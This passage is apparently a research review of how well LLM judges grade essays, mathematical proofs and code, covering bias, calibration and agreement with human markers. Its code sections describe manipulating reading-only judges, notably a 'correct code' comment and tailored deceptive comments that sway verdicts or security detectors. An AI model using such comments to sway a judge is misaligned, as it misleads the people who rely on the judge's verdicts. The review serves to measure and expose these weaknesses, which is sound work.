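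The headline is accurate about the average, but the LLMs' failure to separate good essays from bad ones is more serious. According to Kay and colleagues' statistical model, an LLM would give about 66 to an essay that the human marker gave 50, and about 67 to one the marker gave 80.

Some of this is a statistical artefact. Each essay had one human marker, and an essay with an unusually high mark is more likely to have had a generous marker. If two markers' scores would correlate at 0.7, as raters' scores do on ASAP, the best guess at the true quality of an essay marked 80 is 66 + 0.7 × 14, or about 76. A perfect judge would then seem to mark it 4 points too low. That leaves about 9 of the 13 points unexplained, so the compression is probably real but smaller than it looks.

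A larger study found the same pattern. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a project led by the University of Cambridge, compared LLM and human marks for 761 psychology essays from three British universities. It tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 27 prompts each, some of which described the usual distribution of marks and warned against bunching them in the middle. Even with the best prompts, the spread of the LLM marks was only 0.47 to 0.82 times that of the human marks. The table gives results for the three models' combined marks.

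| University | Same degree class as the human mark | Average gap, out of 100 | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

Combining the models didn't fix the compression. They agreed with one another (ICC = 0.91) much more than with the human markers, so they were mostly making the same errors.

Compression is a common fault of LLM judges on essays, but it doesn't appear on every task. Sunkavalli tested for it without the artefact by using the two human marks on each ASAP essay. The essays were sorted by the first rater's mark, and the judge was compared with the second rater, whose errors had no influence on the sorting. Compression was still clear on two of the four tasks, absent on a third, and reversed on the last, which consisted of long narratives.

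*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), however, reports that LLMs scored Estonian exam essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters, and always within the range of the human scores. The differences between the three British universities suggest that this result may not hold for other exams.

### Why some studies find leniency and others harshness

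Kay and colleagues found mostly lenient judges, while Sunkavalli found mostly harsh ones, as did Kucia and colleagues. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, also found mostly harsh judges, using early versions of ChatGPT and Llama. These results are compatible because severity depends on much more than which model is judging.

How lenient a judge appears depends partly on the human marks it is compared with. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge on ENEM, but on one ASAP task its marks were below the human marks by 27% of the scale. The exams differ in language, rubric, type of student and how generous their markers were, and the audit doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

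When a judge compresses marks, whether it looks lenient or harsh also depends on the mix of essays. Suppose a judge moves every human mark halfway towards 60. A weak class with a human average of 50 gets 55 from the judge, which looks lenient. A strong class with a human average of 75 gets 67.5, which looks harsh, even though the judge has treated both classes the same way.

The prompt can also change whether a model marks above or below humans. GPT-5.1 Instant marked 3.6 points below the human average when it had only the rubric and a single essay, and 7.3 points above it when it marked the essays one after another in the same chat. Kay and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect the model was adjusting its scale as it went along. Kucia and colleagues found that giving Llama 3.1 70B the full rubric instead of a bare 1-to-6 scale reduced its harshness on American school essays from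 0.39 points to 0.05.

Judges are also harsher on some criteria than on others. On a collection of essays by learners of English, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.12 points below the human raters for cohesion but 1.04 points below for grammar, on a scale from 1 to 5. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the judge may have expected the English of a native speaker because the prompt did not mention that the writers were learners, but they didn't test this. Kundu and Barbosa had also found that spelling and grammar mistakes affected the LLMs' marks more than the human ones, so a study that scores grammar separately is likely to report harsher judges than one that asks only about content.

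### What calibration can and cannot repair

Sunkavalli tested three remedies, none of them pre-registered. The simplest is to have people mark some "anchor" essays, measure the judge's average difference from their marks, and correct its other marks by that amount. This reduced the judges' typical error on ENEM from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

The gains stop so early because the average offset is only part of the error. If *D* is the disagreement that remains once the offset is known exactly, and *n* is the number of anchors, then

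typical error ≈ √(*D*² + *D*²/*n*)

The second term is the uncertainty in the estimated offset. Setting *D* to 159 points gives 167, 162 and 160 for the three sizes, which matches the reported figures. By this calculation, a thousand anchors would still leave an error of about 159 points. Stretching the judge's marks to counteract compression, as well as shifting them, reduced the error slightly further, to 154.

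The error that remains after calibration is large for students near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before calibration and 10% after calibration with 100 anchors. But the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the calibrated results were wrong by the human standard. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges should make pass/fail decisions alone.

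Detecting a bias can take far fewer essays than correcting marks for it. In most of Kucia and colleagues' tests on learners' essays, five essays were enough to show that a judge was too harsh. One test needed 1,460 school essays to detect Llama's offset of 0.05 points. Anchors also have to use the same rubric as the real marking. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall ENEM mark instead of five sub-scores, some judges became much harsher and others more lenient.

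Having every new version mark the same set of essays before anyone relies on it can reveal changes in marking. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change between the two Opus versions took about 100. Keeping the old marks on file is important because the old model may no longer be available, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the audit.

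To try to reduce halo, Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges mark each of the five competencies in a separate call. Halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This method takes five times as many calls, but the whole audit of more than 110,000 calls cost only about $460.

### First language and dialect

Anchors can correct an offset that is the same for all students, but one that differs between groups of students is harder to find. Neither collection in the audit recorded who the students were.

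The TOEFL essays record each writer's first language. Gayed scored all 12,100 with Google's Gemma 3 27B after training it on 480 other essays with human marks. The model put 78% of them in the same band (low, medium or high) as the human raters. Within every band, writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish got higher scores than writers whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. In the medium band, the gap was 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Among essays that the human raters had put in the low band, the model placed 52% of those by the European-language group in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by the East Asian-language group.

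The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain this. Korean and Spanish writers contributed almost the same number, 56 and 52, but Korean writers scored below the average for their band and Spanish writers above it. Gayed suggests that essays by speakers of European languages may have been better than others in the same band, since each band covers a range of marks and the public data don't include exact marks. The remaining possibility he sees is that the model may have responded to features of sentence structure or organization that the rubric doesn't reward.

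A rough calculation suggests that the coarse bands explain only part of the gap. If the marks in each language group follow a bell curve that fits its known shares of low, medium and high essays, European-language essays in the medium band deserve about 0.1 points more on average than East Asian ones. Noise in the human marks increases the expected difference, because a "medium" is more likely to be an underestimate for a writer from a group with higher marks overall. If raters agree about as well as they do on ASAP, the two effects together come to between 0.15 and 0.2 points, about half the observed gap, and the rest could well be bias.

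Not every automatic scorer shows such a gap. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested models trained to score essays for a French language certificate and found no overall bias by gender or by the writer's language. A language bias did appear among essays on which the human raters had agreed poorly, but it was too small and inconsistent to give much support to the idea that bias grows as the standard becomes less clear.

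There is less evidence about dialect. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji in which ten open models evaluated the writers of 260 sets of sentences. Each set expressed the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models associated the dialects with different stereotypes, but they were judging people as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. A rubric might keep such associations out of an essay mark. In the mathematics study by Siedahmed and colleagues, correcting one dialect feature per answer made almost no difference. Neither experiment tested essays, where the language itself may count towards the mark.

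### Is it a bias to penalize informal style?

ENEM's first competency is command of formal written Portuguese. The other four are understanding of the topic, argument, cohesion and a proposal for tackling the problem in the question. Suppose a student argues well but writes informally. A judge that takes two steps, or 80 points, off the first competency is following the rubric. If it also takes one step off each of the other four because of the informal wording, the student loses another 160 points, which the rubric doesn't justify unless the wording makes the argument harder to follow.

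The same 80 points would be a mistake in an exam that tests only knowledge of history. The prompt in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment ruled out any deduction for informality, so the essay penalties were errors under that task's rules.

A judge can also be right to deduct marks but deduct too many. The rubric for the learners' essays includes grammar, so a judge should mark down bad grammar, but Llama 3.1 70B gave about a point less for it than the trained raters did on the same five-point scale.

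Where a rubric is vague about style, human marks offer some guidance. In the psychology essays, OpRaise found that the LLMs gave somewhat higher marks to longer essays and to those with more complex sentences and a wider vocabulary, while these features had almost no relationship with the human marks. By those markers' standard, the LLMs were rewarding features that shouldn't count. But on American school essays, Kucia and colleagues found that length had a correlation of 0.71 with the human marks and only 0.47 with Llama's, so a moderate preference for length can be stronger or weaker than the markers' own, depending on the setting.

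The perturbation test can take account of this if human graders mark the plain and the informal version of each essay with the same rubric as the judge:

excess penalty = judge's penalty − human graders' penalty

If a judge takes off 1.9 points for informal language and human graders take off 0.5, the judge's excess penalty is 1.4 points. If the graders also take off 1.9, the judge is applying the standard as people do. Different graders should read each version of the essay, since someone who reads both will notice what is being tested.

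The graders may still be prejudiced themselves. If they look down on a dialect and the judge has learned to do the same, the excess penalty is zero, although students who write in that dialect lose marks from both. Adding more graders of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. In mathematics, a student who loses marks for the English in a valid proof can show that the proof is valid. The writer of an essay can only appeal to the rubric, and if the rubric rewards formal standard language, the complaint is against the exam board that wrote it.

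## Mathematics: matching an answer, solving the problem, grading a proof

The easiest task for an LLM judge in mathematics is matching a final answer to a key. Deciding which solution is right without a key is harder, and giving partial credit for a written proof is harder still.

### Matching a final answer to a key

A judge with an answer key has to find the final answer in the student's work and decide whether it is equivalent to the key. Equivalent answers can look different, such as 1/2 and 0.5, or "x = 3 or x = −3" and "x² = 9". A short program can handle many cases, and an LLM is useful mainly for answers in forms the program's rules don't cover. Neither has to solve the problem, which is why Claude Opus 5.5 made so few errors with the key in Han and colleagues' solar-cell study. Errors can still occur if nobody has specified how many decimal places to require, or if the judge relies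 on its own solution instead of the key.

A matching answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is sound, so a judge that only checks answers can miss differences between models. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to selection marked 5,062 proofs by six LLMs as correct or incorrect. On problems with a final answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 found the right answer about equally often. When the graders also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

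Matching final answers is also too strict on a good solution with a mistake in its last line, and it can't grade proof problems, which have no final answer.

### Deciding without a key which solution is right

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave eight open models pairs of worked solutions and asked whether the first, the second, both or neither was correct. The judges didn't have the researchers' answer key. These models are long out of date, but the study shows in detail how this kind of judging can go wrong. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, the best judge overall.

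| Problems | All pairs | Solutions with the same answer | Solutions with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 90% | 95% | 70% |
| Multiple-choice algebra and arithmetic | 74% | 80% | 57% |
| Competition problems | 61% | 79% | 49% |

Judges were less accurate on harder problems, and much less accurate when the two solutions disagreed, which is when a verdict is most useful. The best judges recognized more than 95% of the pairs in which both solutions were right but did worst when both were wrong, so their most common error was accepting wrong solutions.

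When only one solution was right, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the right one. Llama's accuracy was sometimes close to 100% when it came from the stronger model, but the judges were often right less than 20% of the time when it came from the weaker one. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. Another possibility is that the judge makes the same mistakes as the stronger model. A problem that a strong model gets wrong is probably hard for the judge too, and if the judge reaches the same wrong answer, it will pick the strong model's solution however it is written.

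The researchers tested for an effect of style by training simple classifiers to predict the verdicts from the solutions' words or part-of-speech sequences. The classifiers predicted about 70% to 75% of the verdicts correctly. But style also indicates who wrote a solution, so it could predict verdicts without causing them. Suppose the strong model wrote the right solution in 75% of the pairs that had exactly one. A classifier that recognized the strong model's style and always predicted a win for it would match 75% of a flawless judge's verdicts on those pairs. Rewriting the solutions in another style without changing the mathematics would be a better test.

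The preference for stronger models does little harm when the aim is to find out which model is better, which the large judges did reliably. It matters more when a judge has to pick the better solution to each problem. The solutions Llama picked were on average only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than those of the better model in the pair. For every large judge, taking a majority vote of the two models' answers and the judge's own did at least as well, on average, as having the judge pick a solution.

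Newer work suggests that presentation has little effect on the best judges. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) checked in *QEDBENCH* whether judges gave higher marks to university-level proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. The correlation was 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick, or about 3% of the variation in their marks. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no significant correlation. But judging without a key is still much harder than judging with one, even for recent models such as Opus 5.5 in the solar-cell study.

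### What a judge has to do with a proof

A judge has to check every step of a proof to accept or reject it. A prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the judge to look for faults such as missing cases, theorems applied without checking their conditions, and proofs of something other than what was asked.

To give partial credit, a grader must also decide how many points to deduct for each flaw. Olympiads mark solutions from 0 to 7, usually with a marking scheme that assigns points to parts of the argument. There is a correct answer as to whether a step is false, but whether to deduct one point or three for it depends on the judgment of the people who wrote the scheme.

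Human graders agree well about validity. When two people graded the same proof for the Open Proof Corpus, they reached the same verdict 90.4% of the time. If each grader errs independently with probability *p*, then

0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

which gives an error rate of about 5% per grader. Agreement on an exact mark is lower. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had two experts mark 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave exactly the same mark to 58% and were within a point of each other on 85%, for a QWK of 0.76.

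### University-level proofs

Gonzalez and colleagues had five LLMs attempt 272 problems from ten fields, which produced more than 1,300 proofs. Then 48 experts with PhD-level training marked the proofs from 0 to 1. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allows for a small oversight but no logical error. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

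Seven LLM judges marked the same work. The table shows three of them. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Valid proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, but only because its errors cancelled out more completely. Compared with GPT-5.2 Pro, it passed more proofs that the experts failed and failed more that they passed. Even GPT-5.2 Pro passed more than a third of the proofs that the experts failed.

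Most judges were too lenient in combinatorics, where Llama's average mark was 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 4 marked about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept routine steps without written justification, while the judges deduct marks for the omission. They also suggest that the judges reward combinatorics arguments that only look rigorous.

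Part of the difference may simply reflect how many of the proofs in each field were valid. The LLMs that wrote them did well in complex analysis and badly in combinatorics, and a judge can be too harsh only on valid proofs and too lenient only on flawed ones. Suppose a judge passes 40% of flawed proofs and fails 12% of valid ones in every field. It would pass 83% of all proofs in a field where 90% are valid, and so look harsh, but 59% in a field where only 40% are valid, and so look lenient. The mix of essays in a class has a similar effect when a judge compresses marks into a narrow range.

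The judges had to give a score before writing any justification, which may have made them less accurate. But in other runs that allowed a written analysis, judges often identified serious flaws and still gave a passing or overly generous score. This suggests that some of the leniency comes from how judges turn the flaws they find into a score.

Changing the rubric barely affected how well GPT-5.2 Pro's marks agreed with the experts'. The correlation was 0.69 under a rubric for general correctness and 0.67 under a stricter course rubric that also penalized using advanced theorems without proof. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that more detailed instructions do little to improve a judge. But the experts had marked only by the first rubric, so a judge that followed the second closely should have agreed with them less. All the judges had a rubric, so the experiment can't show how much worse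 they would have done without one.

### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in model solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to control which errors the judges would face. They chose each error so that it would lose a certain number of points under the marking scheme. These are the 48 solutions the two experts marked. The judges marked them with the reference solution and marking scheme, and also without either.

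With both aids, no judge reached a QWK of 0.70, a threshold some testing organizations use for automated scoring. The best judge reached 0.53 without them. The aids raised QWK by an average of 0.06, but some smaller models did worse with them because they couldn't follow the reference solution and invented details.

Severity varied widely in one comparison of four judges, all given both aids. The table also shows results for the researchers' own method, MABGrader, in which the model first writes a justification for every possible mark from 0 to 7. The model then rates how fair the justifications are over several rounds, returning more often to the marks whose justifications it has rated highly so far.

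| Judge | Average error | QWK | Average error with MABGrader | QWK with MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.69 | 0.59 | −0.60 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +1.35 | 0.45 | +0.34 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +1.73 | 0.33 | −0.98 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.24 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.35 |

The harshest and most lenient judges were 2.93 points apart on average, or 42% of the scale. In Sunkavalli's audit of Brazilian essays, the gap was 22% of the scale. The tests were very different, but these figures are no reason to expect judges to agree more closely on severity in mathematics than in essay scoring.

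MABGrader removed almost all of Kimi's average error, but Kimi's QWK rose only to 0.35. Kimi still gave many solutions the wrong mark, but the marks that were too high now roughly cancelled out those that were too low. Calibration had the same limitation on essays.

These results come from only 48 solutions to six problems, so the exact figures are uncertain. The planted errors may also be harder to find than a struggling student's mistakes, because the rest of each solution came from a correct and well-written proof.

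### Why other studies find judges as good as experts

LLM judges did much better in two studies of pass/fail grading. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave every judge a reference solution for each olympiad problem but no problem-specific marking scheme. On 200 proofs, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass/fail decision 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 85.5%. GPT-OSS cost $0.32 for the whole set and Opus $32.45. Three further runs brought the average for GPT-OSS down to 85.1%, about the same as Opus.

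Because most of the proofs were bad, failing all of them would have given 71.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.72 for GPT-OSS and 0.68 for Opus. These are good results, but the judges still passed some wrong proofs. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, Grayzel also tried passing a proof only if three cheap judges all accepted it. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed this way.

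The Open Proof Corpus tests how well models grade proofs without reference solutions. On 292 proofs, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time with a single judgment and 90.8% with a majority vote of five. Two human graders agreed about as often, though Dekoninck and colleagues measured human agreement on other proofs from the corpus. If human labels are wrong 5% of the time and GPT-5's errors are independent of them, 90.8% agreement implies that GPT-5 is also wrong about 5% of the time. Weaker judges did far worse. GPT-4.1 matched the human verdict 61.4% of the time, less than the 64% it would have reached by rejecting every proof.

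These results are compatible with those of Ospanov and colleagues because a pass/fail decision ignores most disagreements about partial credit. If a human gives a proof 4 points and a judge gives it 1, both have failed it, so they agree. QWK counts the same pair of marks as a squared difference of nine. Both studies tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had 86% agreement on Grayzel's 200 proofs but a QWK of 0.59 on the planted errors. Grayzel's judges were also limited to four marks (0, 1, 6 and 7). Grayzel recommends the more expensive models if the mark has to reflect how good a proof is, because their ranking of the 200 proofs was somewhat closer to the human ranking.

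The studies differ on how much a reference solution helps. Grayzel notes that cheap judges working without a reference were about 10% less accurate than the best models in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*. He suggests that the reference closed this gap in his own test. In the Open Proof Corpus, adding a reference lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 0.3 points and raised that of the weakest model tested by 4.7, but none of the changes were significant. Both findings would make sense if a reference mainly helps judges that couldn't have proved the result themselves. Even then, it helps less than an answer key, because a valid proof can take a different route and an invalid one can follow the reference until a single bad step.

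A marking scheme specifies how many points each part of a proof is worth, which even a better mathematician couldn't work out without it. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that problem-specific schemes were important for matching expert marks, as were a strong model and combining several judgements. Ospanov and colleagues always provided the scheme and the reference solution together, so their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

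### Where proof grading resembles essay grading

Proof grading most clearly resembles essay scoring in that judges differ in severity. In Grayzel's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked proofs 0.79 points too low on average, and Google's Gemma 4 31B marked them 0.51 too high. Ospanov and colleagues found a similar figure for DeepSeek, −0.69, with different proofs and a different prompt. DeepSeek's severity may therefore be fairly stable on olympiad proofs, whereas Llama 3.3 was lenient on one essay exam and harsh on another.

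Proof marks also change between versions of a model. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), Gemini 2.5 gave the same proofs 0.34 points more than Gemini 3.1 on a seven-point scale, using the same rubrics. Gemini 2.5 gave partial credit for work that Gemini 3.1 marked at zero, but it gave full marks less often. This pattern resembles the compression of essay marks. The human marks were closer to Gemini 3.1's.

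The wording of the grading instructions also affects the marks. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six current models mark a university exam in discrete mathematics using two prompts. The first demanded complete justification, and the second gave credit for valid ideas despite imperfect wording or notation. The second prompt brought all six models closer to the human marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's typical error on the exam total fell from 12.7 points to 8.0. But the correlation between its totals and the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so it may have ranked the students less accurately. With only 28 students, that drop could be due to chance.

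The closest parallel with essays is disagreement about how serious an error is. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared how a graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built on o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, marked 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. The two assistants chose the same rubric level for solution quality 87% of the time. The LLM agreed with the graduate 67% of the time and with the undergraduate 63%. On the last part, which built on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but the LLM agreed with either of them only 33% of the time.

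When the two assistants disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. The LLM often found the same error as the assistants but treated it as more serious. It also took marks off for omitting steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* deals with the last issue by grouping each problem's known solutions by method and writing a separate rubric for each group.

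Some of the disputed grades in Grayzel's study also depended on grading conventions. He had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 proofs on which the three-judge rule and the human grader disagreed, without telling it either verdict. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the judges on 18. Its decision typically depended on a specific technical point, such as whether a student may cite a classical theorem without proving it, which a competition has to settle by making a rule.

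When graders in the Open Proof Corpus disagreed about whether a proof was valid, it was usually because one of them had overlooked an error, and clearer instructions couldn't have prevented the disagreement. Once someone points out a false step, the grader who missed it has a reason other than taste to change the verdict. By contrast, two people can disagree about whether an essay is persuasive even if both have read it carefully.

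Overlooked errors also help explain why repeated marking can be more useful for proofs than it was for essays. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, marks from a single reading by Nvidia's Nemotron correlated at 0.56 with human marks on 90 proofs, and about eight of Nemotron's marks were far off. Averaging five readings raised the correlation to 0.73. A judge that misses a crucial gap on one reading may well find it on the next, but repetition doesn't help if the judge misses the gap every time. Ospanov and colleagues gained only about 5% in QWK from a majority vote of 16 readings, with settings that kept the readings similar.

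### What a machine-checked proof settles

A proof assistant such as Lean removes the need to judge whether a proof is valid. The author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. If the check succeeds, the formal statement is proved, and neither the proof's style nor its author's reputation can affect the result.

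Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that a model translating a problem into Lean may prove a weaker or different statement, and that spotting this takes an expert. A failed check doesn't show that a student's written proof is wrong, since the fault may lie in the translation. The check also gives only a pass or a fail, so a grader would still need to decide how many of the seven points to give a proof that is sound except for one missing case.

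## Code: running a program compared with reading it

A grader can check a program by running it, or by reading it and working out what it would do. A test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should give. Testing software runs the program on the input, compares its output with the expected one, and reports a pass or a fail. Comments in the code cannot change that result, because the computer skips them. An LLM judge without tools has to read the program, including the comments, so they can affect its verdict.

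### One program checked in three ways

This short Python program is supposed to print the number of primes up to 300.

```python
count = 0
for n in range(2, 301):
    for d in range(1, int(n**0.5) + 1):
        if n % d == 0:
            break
    else:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

For each number *n*, the inner loop tries every divisor *d* from 1 up to the square root of *n*. If *d* divides *n* exactly, `break` ends the inner loop. The `else` block, which adds one to the count, runs only if no *d* divides *n*. The divisors mistakenly start at 1. Every number is divisible by 1, so the inner loop always breaks at once and the program prints 0. If the divisors started at 2, it would print the correct answer, 62.

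A test catches this immediately because the program prints 0 and the test expects 62. A judge that only reads the code has to notice the 1 and work out its consequences. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) opens with nearly the same program. The judge in its example correctly called the program wrong, but accepted it when an added comment credited the code to an expert. The comment would not change the test result.

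Tests can still miss mistakes. Suppose a program for counting the primes up to *N* correctly starts at 2 but leaves out the `+ 1` needed to include the last divisor it should try. It correctly gives 0, 1 and 2 for *N* = 1, 2 and 3. For *N* = 4 it gives 3 instead of 2, because it never tries dividing 4 by 2. If the tests use only the first three inputs, the program passes, though a careful reader could spot the error.

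### What tests miss

Most of the evidence on incomplete tests comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as working if it passes the project's own tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that some of these tests never run the code that the patch affects, while others run it but check too little of what it does.

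*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to display. Another function, `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links, also needed a change, but the tests checked only the output of `escape()`. A patch that left `urlize()` broken therefore passed every test.

Estimates of how often passing patches are wrong vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports 26.8%, but calculates it by subtracting one pass rate from another. If that figure is in percentage points of all patches, the share of passing patches that were wrong would be above 26.8%.

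*SWE-Proof* also tested patches more aggressively. An automated auditor wrote new tests for each passing patch, looking for any input on which the patch failed but the developers' fix succeeded. This can find real mistakes, but it could also count a patch as wrong for handling an unusual input differently when the problem report allowed either behaviour.

Tests can also fail correct programs. *SWE-ABS* treats passing the tests as necessary for a correct patch, but that holds only if the tests accept every valid solution. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) selected problems from three benchmarks and had to screen out tests that depended on how the developers had written their fix. Such tests penalize a correct patch for differing from the developers' version, much as a grader might penalize a good essay for differing from a model essay.

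A formal specification, which states mathematically what a program must do, can close much of this gap. In *SWE-Proof*, some coding agents wrote their own specifications before fixing the problem. The auditor's extra tests lowered their pass rate by 27.0 points when the specification was in structured English, and by 0.1 points when it was formal. Somebody still has to check that the specification describes the right problem, as with a machine-checked proof in mathematics.

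### Comments that change the verdict

Moon and colleagues tested how easily surface changes sway judges that read code without running it. They took 200 beginners' contest problems for each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong program per problem. People had written all 2,000 programs, and the wrong ones ran normally but gave wrong answers. The researchers removed the original comments, then made six changes that did not affect what each program did. The judges saw the task and the program, but no tests or reference solution, and had to reason step by step before giving a verdict.

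The table shows the results for GPT-4o on the Python programs.

| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 84.6% | 60.8% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% |
| Comments misdescribing the task | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% |
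| An extra function that is never used | 77.7% | 67.2% |

Comments that misdescribed the task had the largest effect. In Java, they lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs by 26.7 points, from 86.5% to 59.8%. These comments are arguably more than a surface change, because a wrong description of the task might also confuse a human reader. The words "correct code" are a purer test of a surface change, since they give no information about how the program works. Comments crediting an expert had little effect on average, so the prime-counting example is not typical of them.

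GPT-4o accepted more than a third of the wrong Python programs even without any changes. Its average accuracy on correct and wrong programs was 74%, and stayed between 71% and 75% after every change. Overall accuracy alone would have hidden almost all of the bias, because a comment that made the judge accept more wrong programs also made it accept more correct ones.

The same bias can raise the accuracy of a judge that is too strict. Llama 3.1 70B accepted only 49.0% of the correct Python programs at first, but 83.3% when they included the comment "correct code". This gain was larger than the drop in its rejection of wrong programs, from 83.5% to 58.1%, so its average accuracy rose from 66% to 71% although it was no better at finding mistakes.

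Adding useless code can also make an LLM judge more likely to accept a program, whether or not it is correct. When Moon and colleagues put eight unused functions into each Python program, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89% of the correct programs, up from 80%, and rejected 47% of the wrong ones, down from 64%. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length.

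The researchers also asked Gemini to write test cases before judging. The "correct code" comment then lowered its rejection rate for wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but its average accuracy without any added comment fell from 72% to 67%. The researchers seem to have done this entirely through the prompt, so Gemini would have had to predict the program's output for each test. A judge that misreads a program can make the same mistake when it predicts the output.

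All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the experiment doesn't seem to have been repeated on judges from 2026. Results from related work on finding security flaws conflict. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) cites evidence that the best models have learned to resist deceptive comments, whereas *ALIBI* (2026) found that comments could still mislead all four LLM-based detectors it tested. Those comments were tailored to the detectors, so the result doesn't show that a simple "correct code" comment would still work.

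The findings are compatible with the near-zero style effect that Jadhav and colleagues found on simple programming answers. Informal wording gives no information about whether a program works, while the most effective comments here contained claims about the program itself.

### Notes in the prompt

A claim about a program can also appear in the judge's instructions, outside the code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges 5,352 pairs of answers to coding tasks, each with one right and one wrong answer. The tasks were writing a program, repairing one, and predicting the correct output for a test. The researchers kept the answers the same but added notes that described the first one as, for example, a refined revision, the work of a well-known model or the choice of most developers.

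The table shows how often two small open models chose the correct program in the program-writing task. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge and note about the first program | Correct program first | Correct program second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, no note | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, "confident" tone | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, "highly detailed" | 30.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, no note | 67.5% | 75.4% |
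| Qwen3 4B, "confident" tone | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, "highly detailed" | 57.6% | 80.2% |

When given the note about a confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder chose the first program about 92% of the time regardless of which one was correct, so its verdicts were almost useless. Both models avoided a program described in the note as highly detailed. Moon and colleagues, however, found that useless extra code made Gemini more lenient, so telling a judge that an answer is long evidently has a different effect from having it read a long answer.

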